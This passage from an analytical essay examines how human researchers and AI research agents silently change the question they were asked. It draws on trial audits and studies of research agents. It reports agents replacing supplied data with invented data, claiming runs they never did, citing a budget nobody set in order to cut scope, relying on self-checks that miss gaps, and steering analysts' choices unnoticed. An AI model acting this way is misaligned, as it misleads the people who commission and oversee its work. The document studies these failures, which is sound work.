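The exchange over REEACT, a trial of computerised therapy for depression, went better. It is in the online responses to The BMJ's *Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy (cCBT) as treatment for depression in primary care* (2015). COMPare wrote that the registry listed two measures of depression as the primary outcome, the PHQ-9 questionnaire and an "ICD-10 depression score", and that the paper reported only the first. The paper also turned the questionnaire score into a yes-or-no result and left out a planned measure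 of quality of life.

The researchers replied that their report matched a protocol that had been public for years. They were publishing quality of life separately, with the economic results, as trial teams often do. Their full report to the funder had a chapter on changes to the protocol. COMPare pointed out that the version of the protocol they cited dated from December 2012, three years after data collection began, and that the report to the funder was not yet available when the paper came out.

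The researchers then conceded that their account of the primary outcome could have been better and that "by rule" they had not been entirely transparent. They still objected to the label "outcome switching" and to a public score of 60% for a trial that had taken over 100,000 person-hours. The *BMJ*'s editors admitted they should have caught the discrepancies.

According to the BMJ's correction (2016), the team had reduced the primary outcome to the PHQ-9 before the trial started and never collected the other diagnosis. No result could have influenced that decision. The trial also found no average benefit from the two computer programmes, so the paper did not make the treatment look good. The researchers had made a reasonable change but failed to mention it, and a 149-word correction was enough to fix the omission.

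### The other replies from researchers

Few of the other exchanges ended this way. In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the replies of the 20 research teams that answered a published letter. Some said that the missing results would appear elsewhere, or that the journal had limited their word count. Others argued that the changes did not affect the main finding, or that they had no motive to mislead anyone. COMPare replied to this last group that misreporting is unlikely to be deliberate in every case, but that a culture that tolerates it allows researchers to misrepresent their findings.

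Only eight teams acknowledged a specific discrepancy. Three teams apologised for not going back to update the registry to match the paper, but doing so would have hidden the change further, at least from readers who looked only at the current entry.

Goldacre and colleagues say they can't tell whether the mistaken statements in these replies came from ignorance, a wish to protect a reputation, or both. They were also a party to the dispute, and they chose which passages to quote and judged who was right. But they published the raw data and the correspondence, and they know of only two coding errors among 756 discrepancies.

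*Annals* later changed its policy to require authors to publish a trial's original protocol along with any changes to it, according to Lewis in *Journal to Publish Clinical Trial Protocols*. *Annals* told reporters that it had planned the change before COMPare complained.

### Preregistered psychology

Psychologists who preregister a study choose to record their plan, so one might expect them to follow it or say when they don't. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked every article published with a "Preregistered" badge in *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017, which together contained 27 preregistered studies.

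Twenty-five of the 27 studies (93%) deviated from their plans, which isn't alarming, since deviations can improve a study. The disclosure figures are worse. One study disclosed all its deviations, 15 disclosed some, and nine disclosed none. Altogether, 24 of the 27 (89%) contained at least one deviation that readers could discover only by reading the plan.

*A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that autism researchers did slightly better. Four manuscripts, 28% of the sample, either kept to the plan or disclosed every deviation. Both samples are small, and many of these deviations concern details, such as exclusion criteria, that can change without changing the question.

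In "Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology" (2023), Olmo van den Akker and colleagues compared the hypotheses in 459 preregistrations with those in the published articles. Of the studies, 52% omitted a planned hypothesis, 57% added one, and 18% changed the direction of one. The researchers had expected added and changed hypotheses to be statistically significant more often than the rest, but they did not find sufficient evidence of this.

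### Conclusions that claim too much

A team can report exactly the outcomes it planned and still write a conclusion about something else. Isabelle Boutron and colleagues studied this in "Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes" (2010). They looked for spin in reports of 72 trials that found no significant difference in the primary outcome. They defined spin as reporting that, whatever the motive, presents the treatment as beneficial despite that result or distracts readers from it. A typical method was to emphasise a secondary outcome or a subgroup in which the treatment seemed to work.

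Spin appeared in 18% of the titles and 58% of the abstract conclusions. These rates apply only to trials with a disappointing primary result, where the temptation to spin is strongest. The third report on the invented honesty study has the same fault, because its broad title contradicts the explanation below it.

Spin also affects expert readers. In a 2014 experiment, Boutron and colleagues rewrote abstracts of cancer trials to remove spin, then had 300 clinicians read either the original or the rewritten versions. Those who read the originals rated the treatment 0.7 points more beneficial on a ten-point scale.

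### A human base rate

Between a fifth and a third of published, registered trials probably contain an undeclared change to a primary outcome. COMPare's 19% and Ewart and colleagues' 31% are the best figures because both leave out declared changes. Chan and colleagues' 62% may be more accurate for trials that nobody had to register. If changes to any outcome or any detail of the plan count, the rate rises to between 70% and 90%.

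None of these figures measures how often researchers silently substitute one question for another. Many of the changes are too small to do that, and the auditors seldom know whether a change was justified. Even the number of differences they find depends on which documents they can read. *Availability of protocols for assessing selective outcome reporting* examined 274 trials from leading general medical journals. Using registry entries alone, the auditors suspected selective reporting in 77 trials and could not decide on another 30. When they could also read protocols, some of these verdicts changed in each direction.

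The audits also miss some substitutions because auditors compare a report with the researchers' plan, and the commissioner's question may be in neither. Suppose the honesty team had cut the large model and the long tasks first, then preregistered the small study and followed that plan exactly. An auditor would find no discrepancy, although the team had dropped the head of safety's question before writing the plan.

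These percentages are therefore not directly comparable to a count of AI agents that dropped part of their task. The human figures come from peer-reviewed papers, written after projects that often lasted years, during which researchers had many legitimate reasons to change course. An agent's report is usually unreviewed and produced within hours or days. People who check agents can often read the log and see abandoned experiments that a human team would never have to reveal. They may also count a dropped experiment as a failure, whereas a medical auditor would look only for a missing outcome.

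A fair comparison would give human researchers and agents the same written question, budget and instructions about reporting changes. Judges who did not know which reports came from people would compare each report with the question and count the changes that altered the question and, separately, the changes that the report disclosed.

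## Controlled experiments on the choices research agents make

Audits like COMPare can show that a report departs from its plan, but they seldom show why. An experimenter can look for a cause by giving a research agent the same task many times and changing one thing, such as the order of the options. If the agent's choices shift with that change, the experimenter has found a cause. The method suits agents well because they can plan the same study a thousand times without remembering earlier attempts, which no human team could do. But the tasks have to be short and cheap to run, so the results can't show how often agents make the same choices in open-ended work that lasts for days.

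In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh and her co-authors (2025) described controlled experiments on Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source agents from 2025 that do machine-learning research and write papers about it. They looked for four faults: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, leaking test data into training, misusing measures of success, and picking the best result after seeing them all.

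### Easy datasets and popular datasets

A benchmark is a shared dataset on which researchers compare their methods. An agent may test its method on an easy benchmark to get a good score, or just because everybody else uses that benchmark. To separate these two reasons, the researchers invented a task in which the agent had to develop a program that decides whether a row of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule. The agent could choose among 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty. The researchers had built all 20, so none of them was popular.

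One version of the instructions also listed the best accuracy so far on each dataset, which is a strong hint about which datasets are easy. The other version left these scores out. If an agent prefers easy datasets only when it can see the scores, the scores must be the reason.

The AI Scientist v2 behaved this way when it wrote 1,000 study plans under each version. Without the scores, its choices were spread fairly evenly, with 18% at the easiest level and 23% at the hardest. With the scores, 47% were at the easiest level. Only about a third of the plans named a dataset, although the instructions required it. The instructions also told the agent to justify its choice partly by how the datasets "align with your algorithm's strengths", which comes close to encouraging a favourable choice. A more neutral instruction might have produced a smaller effect.

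Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets. In 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list, whatever the list's order, and removing the scores barely changed this. A scientist reading the resulting paper would have no reason to suspect that the order of a list had determined which version of her question the agent studied.

The researchers stopped these runs before the agents did any experiments, so the results show how agents can narrow a question during planning, but not whether they would have disclosed the change.

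### Agents that replaced the data

The leakage test produced the clearest cases of silent substitution, although the researchers had designed it to catch something else. Machine learning researchers train a method on one part of the data, tune it on a second (the validation set) and keep a third (the test set) for the final score. If information from the test set leaks into training, the score is too high.

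The researchers secretly made a random 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong. With 30% wrong, even a perfect program should score only about 70%, because its correct answers would not match the wrong labels. A score well above that would suggest that the agent had used the test labels. Each system ran 20 times.

The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the ceiling in five runs, and in three of them it reported 100%. But it had not peeked at the test labels. In all five runs it had used only part of the supplied data or had made up a dataset of its own. Agent Laboratory exceeded the ceiling once, by a single percentage point, after testing on a subset. In another run it invented a dataset, and its log gave the reason as faster training or prototyping. Neither of these two papers told the reader, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes left it out as well. (The summary of Kasirzadeh's talk says that these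 systems peek at test data during training, but neither system did so in this test.)

The task was to find out how well a method works on the supplied dataset, but these agents reported how well it worked on different data. If a paper also claimed to use the supplied dataset, that claim was false. Correcting it would make the paper accurate, but the original question would still be unanswered.

Agent Laboratory's run with the invented dataset scored 66%, which is below the ceiling, so the score alone would not have revealed the substitution. Other substitutions with unremarkable scores are just as easy to miss. The researchers blame the systems' internal feedback, which seems to favour quick ways to get a high score. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because they varied only the wrong labels, not the feedback.

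### Choosing the measure and choosing the winner

For the third test, the researchers invented two equally reasonable measures of accuracy. One gave more weight to rows with many different shapes, and the other to rows with many different colours. They put wrong labels on rows of one type, which lowered one measure more than the other. An agent that reports whichever measure looks better should switch measures when the researchers put the wrong labels on the other type of row instead.

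Neither system did this. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the less favourable result. When the instructions listed the colour measure first, Agent Laboratory reported both measures in 17 of 20 runs.

In 16 of its 40 runs, the AI Scientist v2 reported neither of the supplied measures, although the instructions asked for results on them. It reported others instead, such as the training loss, which measures how well a program fits the examples it has already seen. This also changed the question, though the change apparently did not serve to improve the score. The researchers found no evidence of intentional misuse, but a commissioner would still have received the wrong quantity.

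The fourth test examined how each system picks the best of several finished experiments. The researchers gave each system five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. Agent Laboratory picked the top one 78.5% of the time and The AI Scientist v2 82%. The researchers then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best validation score had the worst test score. Agent Laboratory now picked that experiment 43.5% of the time and The AI Scientist v2 31.5%. In 49% of trials, The AI Scientist v2 instead picked the experiment with the worst training and validation scores and the best test score.

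Only the test scores had changed, so they must have caused the shift. A system that picks its winner by test score still answers the original question, but the winner's score will usually be too high because the test data no longer provides an independent check.

### What a reader can detect

The researchers also measured how well a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find these faults. For each fault, they collected 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. The model judged every project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

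| Fault | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The checker had the task description, and therefore the original question, in both conditions, but the paper still gave it almost no information. Comparing a report with the question reveals a substitution only if the report describes the work accurately. A reader can't catch a made-up dataset this way if the paper doesn't mention it.

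Even with the logs, the checker flagged 30% of the sound projects, while catching 78% of the faulty ones. If 20 of 100 projects had a fault, it would flag about 16 of those and 24 of the other 80, so most of its warnings would be wrong. Someone would have to read the logs of all 40 flagged projects. A newer model might do better. The researchers had put some of the faults in by hand, which may have made them easier or harder to find than natural ones.

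The agents in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026. The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, a small OpenAI model that several newer generations have since replaced. The rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the experimental designs would work on any agent.

Two experiments from the summer of 2026 looked at a related influence, the agent's own expectations. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers assigned prior beliefs to agents and logged every analysis they tried. After exploring the data, the agents tended to select final analyses that fitted those beliefs. The article also cites two studies in which agents inflated their estimates when explicitly pushed to, whereas slanted wording alone had only modest effects. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent's beliefs rarely appear in the record of its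 decisions, and that users may guess them wrongly. A reviewer could in principle correct for this if she forms her own view of the agent's choices.

### A trial with human analysts

*Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a randomised trial of whether people form their own view. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what, analysed data for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate the effect of an advisory programme for farms and recommend whether to extend or end it. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), they worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8.

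In the experiment described in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), participants made four choices about the analysis, each with two defensible options. They chose whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, whether to compare farms by adjusting for their differences or by looking at changes over time, which farms to cover, and how to weight the data. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent was instructed to argue for that option honestly and to back down if the data were clearly against it. Participants did not know about the coin flips or the instructions.

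Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A coin flip had decided which option the agent supported, so the participants' own opinions can't explain the agreement.

Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that among participants who took a position before the agent argued for one, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them and 6% switched when it agreed.

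The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of participants recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.069). By then the participants had their results and a threshold to compare them with, but the agent had already influenced those results. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

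Afterwards the participants explained their choices. Most recalled their decisions accurately, but 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

### Human approval as a safeguard

Of the choices agents make, the choice of measure comes closest to a choice of question. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that people followed the agent on this choice in 92% of cases, more often than on any other. The measure can determine whether advice appears to have helped. In an invented example, a farm harvests 5 tonnes per hectare at a cost of $1,000. An adviser recommends more fertiliser, and the farm then harvests 5.5 tonnes per hectare at a cost of $1,200. Yield per hectare has risen by 10%, but yield per $1,000 has fallen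 by 8%, from 5 tonnes to about 4.6.

If the cooperative asked whether the programme makes farms more productive, either measure would be a fair reading of the question. But the two measures lead to opposite recommendations, so the choice between them largely determines the answer. In the trial, a coin flip decided which measure the agent would argue for, and an analyst accepted it. Her report would give sensible reasons for the choice but probably wouldn't mention the agent, and the cooperative wouldn't know that the other measure had been an option.

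This is a problem for any organisation that relies on human approval to stop agents from changing the question. Research on overreliance is usually about people who accept wrong advice, which a second reviewer can catch. In this trial neither option was wrong, so a reviewer looking for errors would have found nothing to object to. A person can sign off on a measure without considering the alternative, or even noticing that there was a decision to make.

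There are fairly strong reasons not to read too much into the 86%, however. The researchers gave the agents firm preferences, and Obozrevatel reports their warning that the influence may be weaker in everyday work. When two options are equally good, taking a well-argued suggestion is a reasonable way to save time. The trial did not test how many analysts would have accepted an indefensible measure. It also had no group that received the same advice from a human colleague, who might have been just as persuasive. The client was fictional, so the analysts' choices had no real consequences for anyone.

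Eleven other analysts chose to work without an agent. Six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used one. The analysts without an agent also had less experience on average, so the comparison proves little, but it does not support the idea that analysts should work alone. KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This is a minor weakness in a study of judgement calls, though an effect of 72 points is unlikely to depend on it.

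The simplest precaution is for the commissioner to choose the measure herself and write it into the task specification. Asking the analyst to commit to a choice before she hears from the agent would probably help less, because many people in the trial abandoned positions they had already taken. The agent can also run every combination of the choices that nobody fixed in advance. Four choices with two options each make 16 analyses, which is little work for an agent, and the results would show the cooperative whether the recommendation depends on the measure. The trial tested none of these precautions.

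### Real numbers in the wrong place

The analysts in the trial gave incomplete accounts of how they had made their decisions. Agents' accounts of their own work can be wrong in a more basic way, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in their study of misattributed numbers. They examined papers that nine AI agents, most of them current or recent, had written on the 15 open research problems of *Into the Unknown*. Because the study was not an experiment, it is weaker evidence about causes, but the agents' task was much closer to real research than a puzzle about coloured shapes.

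The 47 misattributed numbers in their sample follow a few patterns. One paper gave 1.57 as the overhead of a quantum-computing method, but in the files that number was the time in seconds that one step took. Other papers reported a standard deviation as an average, or credited a new method with the score of the method it was supposed to beat.

These cases are false reporting, but they can mislead a commissioner as badly as a substitution would, particularly when the report gives the new method a competing method's score.

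Alfaqeeh and colleagues also broke down the verdicts of the AI judge that had graded all 135 papers for integrity. The judge gave a failing verdict in 52% of its checks on whether the paper matched the code. Typically, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. The judge found results written directly into the code in only 1% of its checks for them. It gave a failing verdict in 27% of its checks on whether the agent had kept to the method it stated in advance. Some of those failures may be substitutions, but 27% is not the substitution rate, because an agent can change its method and still answer the same question.

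The paper did not match the code in 56–84% of the checks on six of the agents, but there were no mismatches for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in the comparison. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which raises the possibility of bias. However, a second judge, built on an Anthropic model, also ranked OpenAI's agents first when it regraded 30 of the papers. It was more lenient, passing 12 of them compared with the first judge's six. The absolute failure rates therefore depend considerably on the judge, but the large gap between agents seems more reliable.

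The researchers built a program that traces each number in a paper by comparing the words around it with the labels in the agent's result files. It certified 85 numbers in their labelled sample, and human readers agreed with 78 of those. But it can certify only about a quarter of the numbers in a typical paper, even though most of the others are also correct. A language model given the same evidence recognised far more of the correct numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.

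In InnovationEval, a 2026 case study that Alfaqeeh and colleagues discuss, agents were supposed to improve on existing methods. They trained nearly identical versions many times, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Tracing numbers would not have caught this. The agents' transcripts show that they were aware of the practice. After the evaluator removed the selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

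Chance alone can produce such an improvement. Suppose a method scores 80% on average, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point between runs. The best of 20 runs will score about 80.9% on average, even though the method is no better. Reporting that score as the method's performance replaces the question "Is this method better?" with "How high can it score in 20 attempts?"

Alfaqeeh and colleagues take InnovationEval as a hint that misattribution may be common, but InnovationEval fits silent substitution at least as well. The best score is a real result of the method that the paper names, so a program that traces numbers to their source could verify it, but a reader has to know about the other 19 runs to see the problem.

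## What the logs of research agents show when a scientist sets the question

To learn about the other 19 runs, a reader has to open the agent's log, which is much more useful if someone wrote down beforehand what the runs were for. In two studies from 2026, researchers had both the logs and a purpose written down in advance. Lee and colleagues gave nine agents the same 15 problems and read 64 of the logs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set only two questions, but the people who reviewed the agents' answers had spent months on those questions themselves.

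### Fifteen problems set by scientists

The problems in *Into the Unknown* are follow-ups that ten scientists proposed to their own papers and that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. The scientists also said what a follow-up would have to achieve to satisfy them. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers into draft specifications, which the scientists corrected line by line, making 112 edits.

Some of the edits specified in advance what an agent could change or leave out. One draft called for improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions, and its final version defines the best outcome as a large speed-up on at least four. Another draft prohibited almost all changes to a neural network's design. Its final version allows changes that the agent discloses, tests separately and compares on equal computing budgets. It also makes two large extensions optional, so an agent can skip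 them without narrowing the question.

A submission has to meet three conditions. Integrity means the work has no flaw, such as a number in the paper that appears nowhere in the logs, that would make it untrustworthy whatever it found. Completeness means the required files and records are present. Sufficiency means the work achieves what the scientist asked for. Lee and colleagues wrote two checklists, or rubrics, for each problem, one for integrity and one for the other two conditions. A submission is valid only if it passes every item on both. The specification given to the agents states all these requirements.

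The agents also had no time limit and eight graphics processors for each problem that needed them. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it, up to five times, and asked it to check whether its work was complete.

None of the 135 submissions was valid, and none met all of a scientist's success conditions. The integrity check failed 114 of them. Only three agents passed it on any paper: GPT-6 Astra on 11 of its 15, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. Only one submission, from GPT-6 Astra, was complete.

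The score of zero is partly due to the all-or-nothing marking. GPT-6 Astra passed 84% of the items on the rubrics for completeness and sufficiency. If a problem had only 20 such items, and the agent had an independent 84% chance of passing each, it would pass them all about 3% of the time. When the researchers lowered the pass mark to 90% of the items, GPT-6 Astra met the scientists' success conditions on four of its 15 papers. Nobody gave human scientists the same test, so it's hard to know how many of their follow-ups would have passed.

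The integrity failures are harder to excuse. In 90 submissions the paper did not match its code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. Claiming undone work is false reporting, but an agent that does so has often narrowed the question too. Correcting those claims would turn many of the papers into disclosed narrowings, because they would then admit that part of the work is missing.

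### Sixty-four logs

To find out why the submissions fell short, Lee and colleagues searched the logs for three kinds of behaviour they had chosen beforehand. Claude Opus 5 judged the logs first, and three of the researchers then checked every verdict. All three agreed on 156 of the 192 verdicts and settled the rest by discussion. The researchers classified what the agents did without inferring intent.

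The most common fault was lenient self-checking, which appeared in 58 of the 64 logs. An agent with this fault treats a limited check as proof that it has met a broader requirement, or accepts a result despite evidence against it. Insufficient backtracking appeared in 34 logs. In these cases an agent sees that it has missed a requirement, but writes up the shortfall or settles for a weaker solution when it could have tried something else. Self-directed scope reduction, the unauthorised narrowing described earlier, appeared in 21. Lee and colleagues write that such changes "can be reasonable in research", but they also take them as a sign that an agent can't carry out a specified direction on its own.

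The paper's main results cover 135 submissions from nine agents, but the researchers drew the 64 logs from 105 submissions, the number seven agents would produce. Their table of verdicts also lists only seven agents, although the text refers to all nine. One passage still describes GPT-5.6 Sol as the only agent that passed any integrity checks. The researchers probably added GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 late and did not update everything. The audit therefore leaves out the two agents with the best scores.

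| Agent | Logs read | Logs with scope reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 | 4 |

The overall rate of 33% depends a lot on which logs the researchers read. If each agent counted equally, it would be about 43%. The three agents at the bottom of the table, whose developers have released the models' weights, cut the scope in 12 of 17 logs, while the other four did so in 9 of 47. Each agent has too few logs for its exact percentage to be reliable, but a gap this wide between the two groups is unlikely to be chance.

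The grading also has a weakness, because GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the top-ranked agent. To check the judge, the researchers asked the original scientists to read three AI-written follow-ups each, without knowing which agent had written which. The judge's verdicts on whether a paper had met its goal matched all 41 of the scientists' verdicts. But GPT-6 Astra wrote none of those papers, so this check can't show whether the judge favours its own papers.

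### What the agents cut

The log excerpts in the paper show how much the changes vary. The next four cases all come from Claude Opus 4.8, one of the older agents in the study.

One problem called for a better way to choose the next measurement in an automated experiment. The agent had to compare its method with others on five test functions, with ten runs each from different random starting points. It ran one rival method, a fixed grid, only once because the grid involves no randomness. Lee and colleagues count this as scope reduction because the specification required ten runs, although the other nine would have given the same result. But the agent then wrote in its record of the work that every method, including the grid, had ten runs.

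Another scientist wanted to adapt a method for simulating quantum systems to chips where each qubit can interact only with its neighbours. The specification called for runs on four test problems and two chip layouts. For the two problems that needed the most computation, the agent skipped one layout and copied the numbers from the unrestricted version of the method, arguing that its own version would produce exactly the same circuit there. It had confirmed this on the other two problems, and it recorded the missing runs as "reduced by a proven equivalence".

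If the argument is correct, the runs would have given the same numbers, much as Pólya's pupil loses nothing by solving for y first. A scientist may still prefer the runs, because earlier in the same project the agent had declared a calculation sound and later discovered that its checks could not have detected a wrong coefficient. Its final check on the two chip layouts also examined only one of them but reported a pass for both.

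A third problem concerned simulations of what happens inside a metal when a fast particle strikes an atom. These simulations blend two models of the forces between atoms, one for ordinary conditions and one for extreme heat, and a switching function sets the mix. The scientist wanted to replace the existing switching function, which was a rule of thumb, with one that was based on physics and kept the simulation stable up to higher energies.

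The agent started 48 simulations, stopped them because it judged them too slow, and launched a smaller set. It then wrote that it had "budget for only ~25-30 cascades total" and had to cut the scope, although nobody had set such a budget. Next, it decided to base its stability claim on a mechanism instead of a measured limit. The original paper attributed the instability to atoms that spend too long on the extreme-heat model, so the agent used snapshots from existing simulations to calculate that its new switch would leave fewer atoms on that model.

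The agent reduced the direct test to six simulations at a single energy. Both switches stayed stable, so the test could not show that the new one was better. The agent also ran the old switch at only one of the four settings in its plan. In its text for the paper, the agent admits that neither switch became unstable and explains that this energy is "where our budget stops".

In the plasma problem, the scientist asked where a theory about crossing laser beams in a magnetised plasma stops matching detailed simulations. The agent ran simulations over half the published length. To check that this was safe, its plan required the short simulations to reproduce the published relative response with a discrepancy of at most 0.30, though the absolute gain could differ. They failed at two of the four test points, and the worst discrepancy was 0.81.

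The agent then wrote that the correct test was whether the theory, applied to the shorter length, predicted the results of the shorter simulations. Three of the four points passed this test. The paper reports that the original test failed and explains that part of the effect builds up along the beam's path, which is a respectable physical reason for changing the test. But the scientist wanted to know where the theory fails, and the agent was now using agreement with the theory as evidence that its simulations were sound.

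| Change | Disclosure | Preservation | Bearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grid run for ten | No, the record claims ten | Yes | Unaffected |
| Copied results for one chip layout | Yes, in the record of the work | Yes | Unaffected if the argument holds |
| A mechanism for a measured energy limit | Partial, with a misleading reason | Doubtful | Weak, since both switches stayed stable |
| A new test for the short plasma simulations | Yes, with the failed test and a reason | Yes | Uncertain, since the new test leans on the theory |

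The metal simulations come closest to a silent substitution. The scientist asked for a measured improvement and got an explanation of why there might be one. A reader who believed the remark about the budget would also think the agent had run out of resources.

Lee and colleagues put the plasma case under lenient self-checking and insufficient backtracking. They don't class it as scope reduction, because the agent finished the simulations it had planned. Their count of 21 therefore includes a grid that hardly mattered but omits a replaced test that might matter a good deal. The count covers departures from instructions, so it doesn't measure how many silent substitutions occurred.

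### Incomplete checks and weaker claims

Some agents didn't disclose gaps in their work because their checks could not detect them. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two problem sizes, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a completion check that took its list of runs from that script, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs were missing. The agent kept relying on this check in later reviews. A check against the scientist's specification, or even the agent's own original plan, would have caught the omission.

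In other cases an agent does the work, gets a disappointing result and changes the claim. One scientist wanted a quantum algorithm whose number of steps grows more slowly as the user demands more accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 fitted the growth rates and got an exponent of 2.08 for its new version against 1.56 for the old one, which it called the "wrong direction". But over the range it had tested, the new version needed about half to three-quarters as many steps for the same accuracy. The agent called this "the honest result" and decided to present the paper as a constant-factor reduction in steps, leaving the better growth rate as a theoretical claim.

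The saving may be useful, but the scientist asked a different question. If the fitted exponents are right, the new version will eventually need more resources than the old one, however few it needs at first. The scientist needs to see both exponents next to the saving to understand this.

Lee and colleagues count the change of claim as insufficient backtracking because the agent stopped pursuing the goal when it had no deadline and could have tried another approach. They do not object to negative findings as such.

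### Two unpublished papers

The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues behaved in much the same way, though they had far more freedom. The researchers took the central question of a finished but unpublished paper, gave it to an agent, and asked the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, because it isn't online yet, and the reviewers know the problem extremely well.

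One question was about models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when such a model has become less accurate on new data. The alarm had to work without the correct answers for that data and exploit something particular to this type of model. The other question was whether one can split a language model's "persona" into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. This agent had to include at least one test of a behaviour it had not trained the model to show.

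Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 for its own model use, access to rented graphics processors for experiments, and six days, including a one-day extension. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1.

The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial data and dropped them quickly. The TabPFN agent went through six approaches in the first 14 hours, then argued that no alarm of the required type could exist and wrote a paper about that. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It gave up its most ambitious claim, that traits carry over to untrained behaviour, after one early test found no evidence for it.

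The agents also had AI reviewers, which repeatedly told them their papers weren't good enough. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, an agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents responded to fundamental criticisms by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. David Africa, one of the human reviewers, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one. Neither agent started over, and each spent less than half of its $3,000.

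The researchers repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software. The model spent its $3,000 in just over two days and used more realistic data, but it also ended with a negative finding and no new contribution.

### Honest papers that leave the question open

Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, gave it the lowest possible mark for quality but called its honesty "commendable" in the same box. He thought the agent had documented its limitations very well, if anything too well.

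Kirgis and colleagues agree that the agents were honest. They went through the model calls and the code and found no significant reward hacking, in the sense of hiding or misrepresenting experiments to support a more compelling conclusion. The agents had started with more marketable claims but gave them up. On five occasions a subagent, to which the main agent had delegated work, invented or misrepresented results, and the main agent caught it each time. This was better than many collaborators had predicted in a survey before the experiments, in which seven of 11 expected an agent to cherry-pick its results.

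Some collaborators nevertheless argued that settling so early on a negative result resembled reward hacking. Kirgis and colleagues reply in a footnote that their definition of the term covers only papers that deceive the reviewer into giving a high score to a marketable but unsupported result.

That definition settles the argument too easily because it requires the deception to succeed, and no agent could meet it with a paper that every human reviewer rejects. The collaborators have a better case than the footnote suggests. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead. A negative result is the only paper an agent can always write, and weaker tests let it finish sooner. Kirgis and colleagues say the lack of an option to report failure may have led to the negative paper.

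On the other hand, an agent pursuing only a high score would hardly have abandoned its most attractive claims, or stopped with most of its money unspent and its own reviewer still rejecting the work. Poor judgement explains the agent's behaviour at least as well as score-seeking does. The logs probably can't show which explanation is right, but a commissioner doesn't need to know. Either way, she has no reliable warning when something goes wrong, and she needs to know whether the question is still open.

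"I tried six signals and none of them worked" would be a disclosed narrowing, and she could hire somebody to try a seventh. "No such signal exists" is a much larger claim that would give her a reason to stop looking. Nguyen's main criticism was that the agent had gone from the first claim to the second, which he called "a huge leap". The agent's own AI reviewer had made the same objection.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that a usable signal exists, and that each attempt has a 20% chance of finding it if it does. If the signal exists, six independent attempts would all fail 0.8⁶ ≈ 26% of the time. After six failures, the probability that a signal exists is therefore 0.26 / (0.26 + 1) ≈ 21%. This is discouraging, but far from proof that there is no signal, and failed tests on small or artificial data would lower the probability less.

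The negative claim was partly correct. If the right answers change while the data going into the model stays the same, an alarm that monitors only the data can't detect the change. But the agent's broader conclusion, that looking inside the model gives no advantage, was based on the six attempts.

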